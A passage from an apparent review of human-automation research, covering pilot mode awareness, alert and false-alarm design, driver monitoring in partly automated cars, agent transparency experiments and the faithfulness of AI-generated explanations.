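The model's predictions for these six conditions correlated with the observed miss rates at 0.72. This is encouraging, but a correlation that high among six points would arise by chance about one time in ten. Wickens and colleagues also chose comparisons that had already shown strong effects. The model is more useful for spotting a bad layout before anyone builds it than for predicting exactly how many pilots will miss a signal.

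### Pilots and their mode displays

Modes are hard to make noticeable because they can change without any action by the pilot, and the aircraft may not behave differently until later. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) adds that on Boeing's flight decks, pilots select modes on one panel but must look at a separate display to see which modes are active. A pilot who has pressed the right button may therefore assume the aircraft has entered the mode.

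Mumaw, Nadine Sarter and Wickens studied what pilots look at. Ten captains and ten first officers, all working Boeing 747-400 pilots, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers included events that tested monitoring, such as a late change of runway and instructions that took the aircraft out of its planned mode. Three times they artificially changed the mode on the display to see whether the pilot would notice. After the flight, they also tested what the pilots knew about the automation.

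Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found that pilots monitored basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the displays of what the automation was doing. The pilots often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active and missed changes that the automation made. Sometimes they looked at the mode but did not think about it enough to understand what the aircraft would do next.

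The last of these failures limits what salience can achieve. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite the study as evidence that a person can look at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. They add that people can know things they have not looked at directly. An eye tracker can therefore show whether a pilot looked at the mode display, but not whether the pilot understood it.

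The SEEV model accounted for about 75% of the variation in how the pilots divided their gaze across the cockpit, so they seem to have looked mainly where they expected useful changes, which is not necessarily careless. Speed and altitude also show whether the aircraft is flying safely now. The mode matters more for what will happen next, so it is easy to neglect until something goes wrong.

A second pilot may not catch what the first one misses, because both may be watching the same display. The 747 study couldn't test this, because an experimenter took the second pilot's place. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that when flying pilots shifted their attention from the main flight display to the navigation display, monitoring pilots did much the same. Similarly, having two nurses on a ward does little to ensure that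 someone checks the pump if both watch the patient's heart rate.

Training could help by changing what pilots expect and value, but the industry has been slow to work out what to teach. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that guidance on monitoring still tends to describe the desired outcome without explaining how to achieve it, and that researchers know too little about what good scanning looks like in different phases of flight.

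### Signals for the skin and the corner of the eye

If pilots are too busy to keep checking a small line of text, designers can signal mode changes through another sense. Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested this with 21 flight instructors, who flew a simulator and had to detect mode changes they had not commanded. One group had the usual visual display, another felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third had both.

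According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), pilots with only the visual display noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Vibration usually shortened response times by about a second, and in one case cut them from about five seconds to two.

Nikolic and Sarter tried signals in peripheral vision, which is good at detecting movement and changes in brightness. They compared the usual mode display with a more conspicuous version and with a strip of light along the bottom of both screens. Both peripheral signals improved detection without making pilots worse at their other tasks, but pilots still missed a considerable number of changes. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes this experiment alongside one on vibration. Vibration had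 its clearest advantage when pilots were busiest, with near-perfect detection.

The signals also gave a little information about what had changed. The lights used two colours, and the wristband vibrated on the inner or outer wrist. Pilots misidentified only one of 576 changes with the lights and seven of 168 with the vibration.

These results are better evidence that vibration gets attention than that it would prevent accidents. Each group in the vibration study had only seven pilots, who knew that detecting mode changes was part of the task. In the model's terms, their expectancy was high, so 83% is probably too high for a small display on an ordinary flight. Pilots also sometimes missed the vibration while using that arm to work the controls, and the shaking of a real aircraft could mask it. A follow-up to the peripheral experiment found that lights were much less effective against a moving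 background of similar colours, which modern cockpits usually have.

Sound can also make the mode noticeable. In 1986 Monk reduced mode errors at a keyboard by about a third by giving each keystroke a sound that depended on the mode. With such sounds, people can hear which mode they are in as they act, whereas an alarm sounds only when the mode changes. But these sounds would be hard to tolerate on a ward with 20 pumps.

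### The cost of getting attention

A signal that operators can't ignore takes their attention from something else. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five ways of alerting controllers who were busy with another task on a large screen. Movement attracted attention better than colour, even animated colour. Controllers sometimes missed notifications, but never when a pulsating box or concentric circles surrounded the aircraft, or when the rest of the screen dimmed. The circles and the dimming were intrusive, so the pulsating box seems the best compromise.

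The timing of an interruption also matters. Sarter describes an experiment by McFarlane that compared several ways of interrupting people. People responded promptly to immediate interruptions but made more errors in the task they had been doing. When they could negotiate the timing, they were more accurate on continuous tasks but risked responding too late. A nurse measuring a dose should probably be able to postpone a reminder to update the chart, but not an alarm that a patient has stopped breathing.

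Even well-founded alerts can become a burden when many arrive at once. In November 2010 an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier and colleagues describe how the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts about the engines, hydraulics, brakes, fuel and flight controls. The alerts often instructed them to repeat the same actions. Eventually the crew stopped going through the alerts and asked what still worked, which gave them a plan for landing safely.

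The crew of Flight 32 needed a display that combined the alerts to show what the aircraft could still do. Reducing false alarms would not have solved their problem, because the alerts were about real damage. Under FAA guidance, warning systems should identify the first event in a series of alarms, which helps an operator find the cause. This would have helped the Flight 32 crew less, because their main problem was working out the consequences.

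### False alarms

Most alarms can be false even when the detector is good, because real events are rare. Suppose software checks hospital pumps for a dangerous fault. One check in 1,000 involves a real fault, and the software detects 99% of these faults. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the checks where the pump has no fault.

In 100,000 checks, 100 involve a fault and 99,900 do not. The software raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

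99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

Detecting every fault would add only one true alarm, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% of checks would make about half of the alarms real. With the same sensors, though, a designer can usually reduce false alarms only by requiring stronger evidence, which makes the software miss more faults.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how nurses respond. Experiments by Bliss and colleagues in the 1990s found that most people respond to alarms about as often as they expect the alarms to be true. If nurses responded to a random 9% of the alarms, they would deal with only about nine of the 99 faults the software detected. Suppose a less sensitive setting detects 90% of faults and raises false alarms on 0.1% of checks. About 47% of its alarms would be real, and nurses who responded to 47% of them would deal with about 43 faults, so this setting would protect more patients.

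The FAA says that people tend to ignore, mistrust or switch off an alarm that is usually false, which it calls the "cry-wolf" phenomenon. It advises designers to consider both how common the event is and where to set the threshold, and to tell users that false alarms are inevitable when real events are rare. Telling a nurse that one alarm in 11 is real may stop her from concluding that the software is broken, but it might also make her less likely to respond to alarms.

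Frequent false alarms don't always make people stop responding. In a 2009 study, Wickens and colleagues examined almost 500 conflict alerts at American air traffic control centres. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts neglected true ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often begun to solve the conflict before the alert came. They could see the aircraft for themselves, so they did not have to decide from the alert alone whether to act. False alarms probably do more damage when checking them is slow or when the operator has no other evidence.

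An alarm can also indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain, as in the likelihood alarms Sarter describes. Under high workload, these are better than on/off alarms at helping people decide whether to interrupt what they are doing. A ward could use a soft light for a possible fault and a loud sound for a certain one. This works only if the software's estimates are good, since a real fault rated as only possible will get the soft light.

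### Highlighting and equal prominence

Highlighting has a similar drawback even without false alarms. In experiments around 2000, Michelle Yeh, Wickens and colleagues asked people to search simulated terrain for military targets. A display marked some of the targets, which helped people find those but made them more likely to miss an unexpected, more important target that was unmarked. If a hospital display highlights an abnormal blood count, a physician may find it sooner but overlook the unhighlighted kidney result that rules out the usual drug.

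The FAA recommends cueing the most important information when an operator has to process it quickly, but warns that wrong cues can be harmful. The experiments with marked targets show that even a correct mark can draw attention away from something else.

The FAA advises designers to make automated and non-automated cues equally prominent (rule 3.12.16), because doing so may suppress automation bias. An automated cue is a conclusion the system has reached, such as "probable sepsis". Non-automated cues are the other information a physician can use to judge that conclusion, such as the patient's appearance and the temperature on the chart. When the conclusion is in large red letters and the evidence is two screens away, a physician can easily read only the conclusion.

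Designers can follow both the rule and the advice to increase salience if they distinguish facts about the automation from its conclusions about the world. A physician may have no other way of learning that the software has stopped receiving laboratory results, so that fact should stand out. If the software concludes that a patient has sepsis, she ought to check, so the conclusion should not be more prominent than the evidence.

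Urgent alarms are an exception. A warning that an aircraft is about to hit the ground has to be more prominent than the altimeter, because the pilot has no time to compare the two. The FAA's wording allows this, since rule 3.12.16 uses "should", while the rule on making failures obvious uses "shall".

Designers can also follow the rule badly by making every reading as bright as the automated diagnosis, so that nothing on the screen stands out. The FAA itself warns that clutter makes things hard to find. It is usually better to make the diagnosis less conspicuous and to put next to it the few readings that could contradict it. Even then, the physician may look at these readings without taking them in, as some students did in the space capsule experiments.

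### Partly automated cars

Drivers of partly automated cars face these problems with far less training than pilots. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. The FAA advises that nobody should have to do pure monitoring for more than 20 minutes at a stretch, and many motorway journeys last longer than that.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as use a phone, when the automation was on. Their mental workload did not differ significantly from that in manual driving, so an easier job can't by itself explain why they paid less attention to the road.

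In 2017, Endsley reported on her six months of driving a Tesla Model S. The problems she described included confusion about which mode the car was in, unexpected interactions between modes, and susceptibility to distraction. One driver's experience with one car can't show how common such problems are. But Endsley had studied automation for decades and knew what to watch for, so an ordinary owner would probably do no better.

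In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the safeguards in its Autopilot system might not prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and suspended the use of Autopilot's steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

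The following April, the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed the investigation that had led to the recall. In more than half of the crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The same day, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, because cars with the update had also crashed. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

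Crashes after an update don't prove that the alerts failed, since even a good remedy would not prevent every crash. To measure the effect, investigators would need crash rates per mile with Autopilot on, before and after the update, on similar roads. The earlier crashes still suggest that inattention was a large part of the problem, because five seconds is a long time for a driver who is looking ahead.

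Many cars now use escalating alerts, which might begin with a message, then add sound, and finally slow the car if the driver doesn't respond. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond to the first reminder, so alerts escalated less often after the first week. The institute concluded that such reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that this doesn't ensure they pay more attention. For example, if a system checks for hands on the wheel, a driver can nudge the wheel to satisfy it and then look back at a phone.

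A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool with a nudge of the wheel, but the 747 pilots showed that people can look at the right thing without understanding it. These reminders are also based on what the driver is doing, whereas Endsley mostly wants information about the machine to be salient. A driver who looks up when the car beeps still needs to see whether the car is steering, whether it has detected the stopped truck ahead, and how soon it will hand back control.

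## Showing what the system is doing and why

Once an alert makes a driver look up, she must work out what the car is doing, why, and what it will do next. Transparency is the extent to which the system shows her these things. It might also make decision automation safer. If people accept bad recommendations because they never see the reasoning, showing it could protect them while keeping the recommendation. Experiments give this idea some support when the advice is wrong and the operator can check it, but they offer almost no evidence about breakdowns.

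### A word with two nearly opposite meanings

Software engineers often call a process transparent when users never notice it. If a hospital's main server fails and a backup takes over without anyone on the ward seeing a change, the switch was transparent in this sense. Hospitals usually want this from a server. But if a pump's flow sensor fails and the pump switches to a cruder one without showing the change, the nurse will keep trusting readings that have become less accurate. With a contract that requires only "transparent automation", the hospital could get a pump that hides this kind of failure from the nurse.

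At a 2019 National Academies panel, Robert Hoffman of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition suggested that "transparency" was the wrong metaphor, since people can't understand what they can't see. He preferred "apparency", but most researchers still use "transparency".

Endsley, on the same panel, distinguished transparency from explainability. Explanations of AI systems usually give the logic behind a particular conclusion, and often come too late to act on. A transparent display continuously shows what the automation is doing, what it plans to do, and whether it can cope with the conditions ahead. If a car brakes because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the driver might learn this afterwards from an explanation, but with a transparent display she could have seen the supposed obstacle before the car braked.

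Researchers also disagree about whether transparency describes the interface or the operator's awareness. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define it as how well an interface lets an operator understand an automated agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, defines it as the operator's awareness of such things. By the first definition, an interface can be transparent even if nobody takes in what it shows. Experimenters vary what is on the screen, so they test the first kind of transparency.

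### Three levels on one screen

Chen and colleagues divided the information an operator needs into three levels, based on Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plan. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that prediction is.

One of their examples is a planning aid for an operator who supervises many unmanned vehicles. In an invented version of the task, the operator must send one of two boats to search a stretch of coast. The aid rates each boat out of ten for speed and concealment, then multiplies the speed rating by three and the concealment rating by two. Boat 1, rated 8 for speed and 5 for concealment, scores 3 × 8 + 2 × 5 = 34 points. Boat 2, rated 6 and 7, scores 32.

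| Level | What the screen adds |
| --- | --- |
| 1. State and plan | "Send boat 1", with its position, fuel and route |
| 2. Reasons | The two weights, the ratings, and the totals of 34 and 32 |
| 3. Outcome and uncertainty | Arrival in 20 minutes; effect of fog on speed unknown |

Suppose the operator receives a message about thick fog on the coast. She knows that boat 1 has no radar and will have to slow down, while boat 2 can keep its speed. With level 1 alone, she has only the recommendation and the message, and has to work out whether they conflict. At level 2, she can see that boat 1 leads by only two points and owes its lead to speed. If the fog cuts boat 1's speed rating to 6, its total falls to 28 and boat 2 is the better choice. At level 3, the aid directs her to the fog by listing it as something the aid couldn't account for.

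A real screen can show some of this graphically instead of as numbers. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which larger icons mark the vehicles that would arrive soonest and faint icons mark those that lack the right equipment. An operator can see at a glance why the aid did not choose the nearest vehicle. Another display shows fuel as a row of blocks with a red line at the point where the vehicle must refuel, so a plan that uses too much fuel visibly crosses the line. To show uncertainty, the designer can widen the margins around a projected path, or colour each source of information by its reliability so that an old weather report stands out.

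Operators do not have to go through the levels in order. Chen and colleagues note that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasons. They also expected extra information to add to the operator's workload unless the system took over some of the calculation.

Bhaskara summarises an alternative scheme, published by Lyons in 2013, which includes showing how the system senses and analyses the world. An operator who knows that a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors can discount its reports when somebody has tampered with the sensors. Lyons also wanted the robot to show what it has inferred about the operator, such as that she is tired. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) similarly extends the three levels so that people can correct a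 system that has misread them.

### More trust is not the aim

Chen and colleagues want people to accept an aid's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. They do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator ought to trust an aid less if the display shows that it is unreliable.

Many experiments combine these two into a single score, the accuracy of automation use. If the aid is right with probability *r*, and the operator accepts a share *A* of its correct recommendations and rejects a share *R* of its wrong ones, then

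accuracy = *r* × *A* + (1 − *r*) × *R*.

The score can improve while the operator gets worse at catching errors. In this example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the operator's figures are invented. With a plain display, she accepts 80% of the correct recommendations and rejects 70% of the wrong ones, so her accuracy is 77%. With a more persuasive display, she accepts 95% of the correct ones but rejects only 50% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 81.5%, but she now accepts 50% of the wrong recommendations instead of 30%. To judge whether transparency makes failures less harmful, we need *R* by itself.

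### Mercado and colleagues' experiment

Mercado and colleagues tested the three levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). College students directed simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, an aid proposed a preferred plan and an alternative, and the student chose between them. Each student completed eight missions at each level of transparency. In three of every eight, the preferred plan was wrong because the aid's calculations left something out, such as the commander's intentions or a new intelligence report.

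At the lowest level, the students saw only the basic plan. The next level added a text box with the aid's reasoning and a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level added information about uncertainty. A wedge became see-through when that factor was uncertain, and the display might include a line of text saying that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

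According to Bhaskara, students accepted 87% of the correct recommendations when they could see the reasons, 11 percentage points more than at the lowest level, where they saw the basic plan. At the highest level, which added uncertainty, they accepted 89%, not a significant change. The 2018 paper reports that overall performance was best at the highest level, where students were best at both following good advice and rejecting bad. Since they accepted good advice about equally often at the upper two levels, the improvement between those levels presumably came mainly from missions on which the aid was wrong. If so, this is the result that matters most for decision automation. Trust and usability ratings rose with transparency, but response time and workload did not.

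The experiment's conditions favoured transparency. The aid was right only 62.5% of the time, so students had good reason to check it. Messages before each mission also gave them the information that exposed its errors, and the display of reasons made it easier to see which message mattered. If the error had been in data that they and the aid shared, like the swapped blood samples in an earlier example, the reasons would have looked sound. Every student had a recommendation on every mission, so the experiment didn't test whether a transparent recommendation was better than none. The aid's accuracy was also just below the pooled estimates of how reliable an aid must be to be worth having.

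A replication by Stowers and colleagues separated the predicted outcome from the uncertainty. Performance was again best with everything on the screen, and workload again did not rise, but students took significantly longer to respond. The 2018 paper suggests that they spent the extra time reading. In an earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues, people classified targets with an automated aid. Information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved their performance but slowed their decisions and added to their workload.

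### When another line of text makes things worse

In two experiments, Wright and colleagues found that more information is not always better, even when the operator has time to read it. They tested three versions of RoboLeader, a planning aid that recommends route changes to someone guiding a convoy of vehicles. The simplest version recommended a change without giving a reason. The second added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the third also showed how old that information was, for example one hour.

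In the first experiment, people had information about their original route but not about the proposed one. Seeing the aid's reason for its proposal made them less complacent and improved their choice of route, without increasing perceived workload. When the aid also showed the age of the report, people did about as badly as those who saw no reason, and both groups reported more trust in the aid than people who saw only the reason.

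Chen and colleagues sensibly recommended showing when information was old, but an hour-old report of fog is hard to use because the fog may since have lifted or thickened. People who couldn't interpret the report's age may have simply accepted the advice. If so, showing the age made them more compliant.

In the second experiment, people had information about both routes, and the benefit of seeing the aid's reasons disappeared. The reasons seemed to harm people who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. This may mean that reasons are most useful to operators who know little about the situation, and that those who already have the facts may do better to look at them directly.

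Selkowitz and colleagues tested four displays for a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of the robot. When the display included predicted outcomes, they were better at understanding the robot's reasons and anticipating what it would do, though these effects accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further improvement. Workload was the same with all four displays.

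### Showing doubt

The mixed results on uncertainty may come partly from how designers show it. People read probabilities badly, especially extreme ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks large. They recommend ranges and graphics over single numbers. For military missions, they also recommend showing the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people take more risks when thinking about losses. But "90% likely to succeed" and "10% likely to fail" are equally true, and a designer who always shows the first may be nudging operators to accept the plan.

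Telling people only how confident a system is seems to help little. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had people agree or disagree with an aid's choice of vehicle, and showed some of them the aid's confidence in each recommendation. This information did not make their use of the aid more accurate. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) also found no benefit from confidence estimates when people had to avoid collisions at sea.

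Displays that identify the source of the doubt have done better. Students in Mercado and colleagues' experiment could see that the aid's uncertainty was about fog, and could look for a message about it. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which coloured markers showed which of an aid's inputs were unreliable, and people's performance suffered less when the task became demanding. Bass and colleagues found that showing the noise in aircraft data helped people more than a single probability did, even when the probability came with the logic behind it. The reason may be that an operator who sees only "70% sure" doesn't know what to check, but these experiments used different tasks and displays, so that explanation needs a direct test.

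Pharmer and colleagues found a form of transparency that worked without taking up screen space or time during the task. Before the task began, they told some people which features of the situation the aid used to form its recommendations. These people followed the aid more and performed better. Because this transparency worked by increasing compliance, operators also need to know when not to follow the aid.

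### Unmanned vehicles in Western Australia

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and their colleagues, based mainly at the University of Western Australia, have run the longest recent series of experiments on transparency. As in Mercado and colleagues' study, participants choose a vehicle for each mission with advice from an aid. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, for example, they have to consider what each vehicle can do, how much each capability matters, and how the environment affects it. The more transparent displays show how the aid weighed these factors and how the vehicles compare.

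Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, varied how risky each decision was and recorded how often people verified the advice, how fast they were and how accurate they were. Across the group's studies, transparency has usually made people moderately more accurate when using the aid. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* bases its sample size on an effect of *d* = 0.43 in the group's earlier studies. Each person in those studies used both kinds of display, and the sample-size calculation is correct only if *d* is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. If the gains follow a bell curve, about two people in three would do better with the more transparent display, and the third would do worse.

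Whether transparency helps an operator may depend on the operator's attention. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency improved accuracy for people who scored higher on a measure of attention, but not for those who scored lower. This fits the space capsule experiments, where some students looked at the right readings without taking them in. It is worrying for long shifts, because tired operators are likely to pay less attention than usual.

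One way to reduce clutter is to let operators choose how much they see, so they can keep a simple screen for easy missions and call up the details for hard ones. In the first experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 students did 150 missions each and could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. Students who could choose their level of transparency were no more accurate than with a fixed setting. They may not have known when they needed the extra information. An operator who is about to accept a bad recommendation usually feels no doubt, so she has no reason to ask for more. When Kornowicz offered people evidence on request, many similarly didn't open all of it.

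Reminders don't seem to solve this. In an experiment reported in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, telling people whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully had no effect on accuracy. The more transparent display improved accuracy, made decisions faster, reduced perceived workload and increased trust in the aid.

It is surprising that transparency made people faster, since it slowed them down in the replication. The reason may be that the displays did different amounts of the operator's work. If a screen shows how two vehicles compare on every factor, the operator no longer has to compare them herself. In the four-stage model, such a screen adds information automation to a recommendation. Part of the benefit that researchers credit to transparency may therefore come from this extra analysis rather than from understanding the aid.

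Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tried to separate the effects of additional information and recommendations by varying them independently. The information improved people's decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although they seemed to examine it more closely without one. This did not support the researchers' prediction that the information would help most without a recommendation. Recommendations also made decisions faster and more accurate overall.

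This counts against a simple preference for information over recommendations, since people who had only the information benefited less from it. Perhaps a recommendation gave the others a hypothesis to test, which is easier than weighing a table of figures. But overall accuracy doesn't show how people did when the recommendations were wrong, and most of the support for preferring information comes from those cases.

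### Navigators and nuclear plants

Most of these participants were students, but two groups of researchers have used tasks closer to professional work. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that in this setting transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Because the navigators' task was to interpret the system, the results are better evidence that they could read the display than that they would have taken over in time.

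Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency in a simulated nuclear plant and distinguished two kinds of automation. One kind is the plant's many small automatic devices, such as a controller that opens and closes a valve to hold a tank at a set level. If the tank begins to leak, the controller lets in more water and the level stays normal, much as the autopilot on the Boeing 747 compensated for its failing engine. An operator can't detect the leak from the level alone, but can infer it if the display also shows the controller opening the valve further and further. Skraaning and Jamieson consider transparency a potentially powerful remedy for this kind of hidden influence.

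They advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts more like an agent, working through tasks and dealing with the crew as a colleague might. A valve controller has one goal and one action, so a designer can show everything relevant in a small space. An agent that runs a start-up procedure has many goals, and its reasons change from step to step, so the designer has to leave most of them off the display and may omit the one that matters. This caution applies to the systems for which Chen and colleagues devised their levels, and to most AI products that companies now call agents.

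### Pooling the results

In Bhaskara's 2017 review of the first five studies that varied transparency in several steps, showing an aid's reasons generally improved performance, but adding still more information sometimes reduced it. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir later reviewed 17 experiments, in a paper that forms part of the dissertation. They found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, though results varied considerably between tasks and displays.

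A meta-analysis of ten experiments gives less reason for confidence, because it did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten experiments with such different tasks could easily miss a real benefit, but the result shows how much the benefit varies.

The effects are clearer when we separate the outcomes:

| Outcome | Effect of more transparency |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Usually better once the reasons are on the screen; further detail helped in some experiments and made matters worse in others |
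| Trust | Often higher, but inconsistent, especially when the display includes uncertainty |
| Workload | Usually unchanged; lower in some of the Australian experiments, higher in Helldin and colleagues' |
| Speed | Unchanged, slower or faster, perhaps depending on how much of the comparison the display does |

The trust row is the hardest to interpret. According to Bhaskara, trust rose in Mercado and colleagues' experiment only when the display included uncertainty, while in Selkowitz and colleagues' experiment it rose when the display added reasons, but not when it added uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies, also reports that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the people who trusted the aid most performed worst, so a vendor whose customers trust a transparent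 product more cannot assume that they also perform better with it.

The reliability experiment compared only medium and high transparency because the lowest level had consistently produced poor results. That is a reasonable way to refine a design, but it means that newer studies increasingly show how to improve a display that already gives reasons. A designer who wants to know how much the reasons themselves help has to go back to a handful of older studies.

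### Does transparency help when the automation fails?

Transparency also helps people when the system's advice is wrong, with some qualifications. In the experiments on unmanned vehicles, the aids made mistakes, and people with more transparent displays generally told good advice from bad more accurately. Mercado and colleagues' results are the most encouraging, because transparency seems to have helped people reject wrong plans too. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people were also less likely to go along with bad suggestions when the system gave its reasons.

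Tatasciore and colleagues warn, however, that transparency can bias people towards agreeing with an aid. A recommendation looks more credible when it comes with reasons, and the reasons for a bad recommendation can look as good as the reasons for a good one. Transparency may make an operator better at telling good advice from bad and, at the same time, more inclined to accept either. Which effect is stronger depends on the display and on how recognisable the errors are. The improvement in judgement has a good chance of outweighing the bias when the operator has her own information to compare with the reasons, as in the fog example, but the bias probably dominates when all her information comes through the aid.

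Frequent errors probably kept people alert here, as in the earlier experiments. If a transparent aid is wrong only once a year, an operator may stop reading the reasons it gives long before the error, because they have always been sound. Researchers have mostly tested transparency with alert operators and good displays, the conditions in which it is most likely to help.

Even if transparency reduces harm, it may not make decision automation as safe as information automation. To test this, an experiment would need to compare transparent recommendations with information alone, and report separately what people did when the system was wrong. Gegoff and colleagues' design comes closest. Its main results favour recommendations, but they combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

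The unmanned-vehicle experiments did not test breakdowns. When the hospital's software goes down, its display of reasons usually goes down with it, so transparency can help the physician only through what she learned while the software was working. If she has read for months why it prefers one antibiotic to another, she could be better prepared to choose alone than someone who has seen only the names of the drugs. But she might have skimmed the reasons and remembered little of them. To find out, experimenters would have to let people work with a transparent aid for a long time and then take it away.

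## Explanations given by AI systems

The planning aid that compares two boats can show its reasons because a person wrote the rule it follows. A learned model calculates its output using millions or billions of numbers set during training, none of which was chosen for a reason an operator could read. Designers therefore have to generate an explanation separately, with another program or with the model itself. The explanation can sound convincing and still misdescribe how the model produced its output.

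### Correct explanations and faithful ones

Suppose a hospital's software diagnoses kidney failure and explains that the patient's creatinine, a waste product in the blood, has doubled since Monday. The physician can check the chart to see whether the creatinine has doubled, but the chart doesn't show whether the software used it in the diagnosis. The software may have relied instead on the patient being on the kidney ward.

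Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what produced the output. A physician can check a single diagnosis of kidney failure without a faithful explanation, because a doubled creatinine level is evidence of kidney failure whether or not the software used it. But she needs a faithful explanation to judge where the software will go wrong. Software that relies on which ward the patient is in could miss kidney failure in the emergency room, and an explanation that cited creatinine instead would hide that weakness.

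Some methods aim at faithfulness but only approximate it. LIME, a common method, removes words from a text, records how the model's classification changes, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The words it highlights are the ones that matter in the simple model. The details that language models usually give to support their answers are a different kind of explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such details are reasons to think the answer is correct and do not necessarily reflect how the model reached it.

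### Explanations that persuade

Early experiments often found that people did better when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was more accurate than the people it advised in nearly all of these experiments. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores, including an explanation that nobody examined.

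They therefore recruited 1,626 people for tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for a review or a short written argument for a logic question.

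On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with highlights as well. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the net effect was small.

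The exception was book reviews, where highlights improved accuracy by 5% over showing only the AI's confidence when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes unaided and had learned to distrust it. The disappointing results elsewhere may be because few participants used the explanations to check the AI. Among those whose comments the researchers analysed, only about 5% said they had used the explanations to validate the AI's reasoning, while 9% had used them to read faster. Poor quality seems a less likely reason, since explanations written by people helped no more than the AI's.

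### Making people think first

If people don't examine explanations, a designer can try to make them think before they see one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour.

A simulated AI suggested ingredient replacements and gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so a person could notice the mistake by looking carefully at the plate.

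Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Thinking first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
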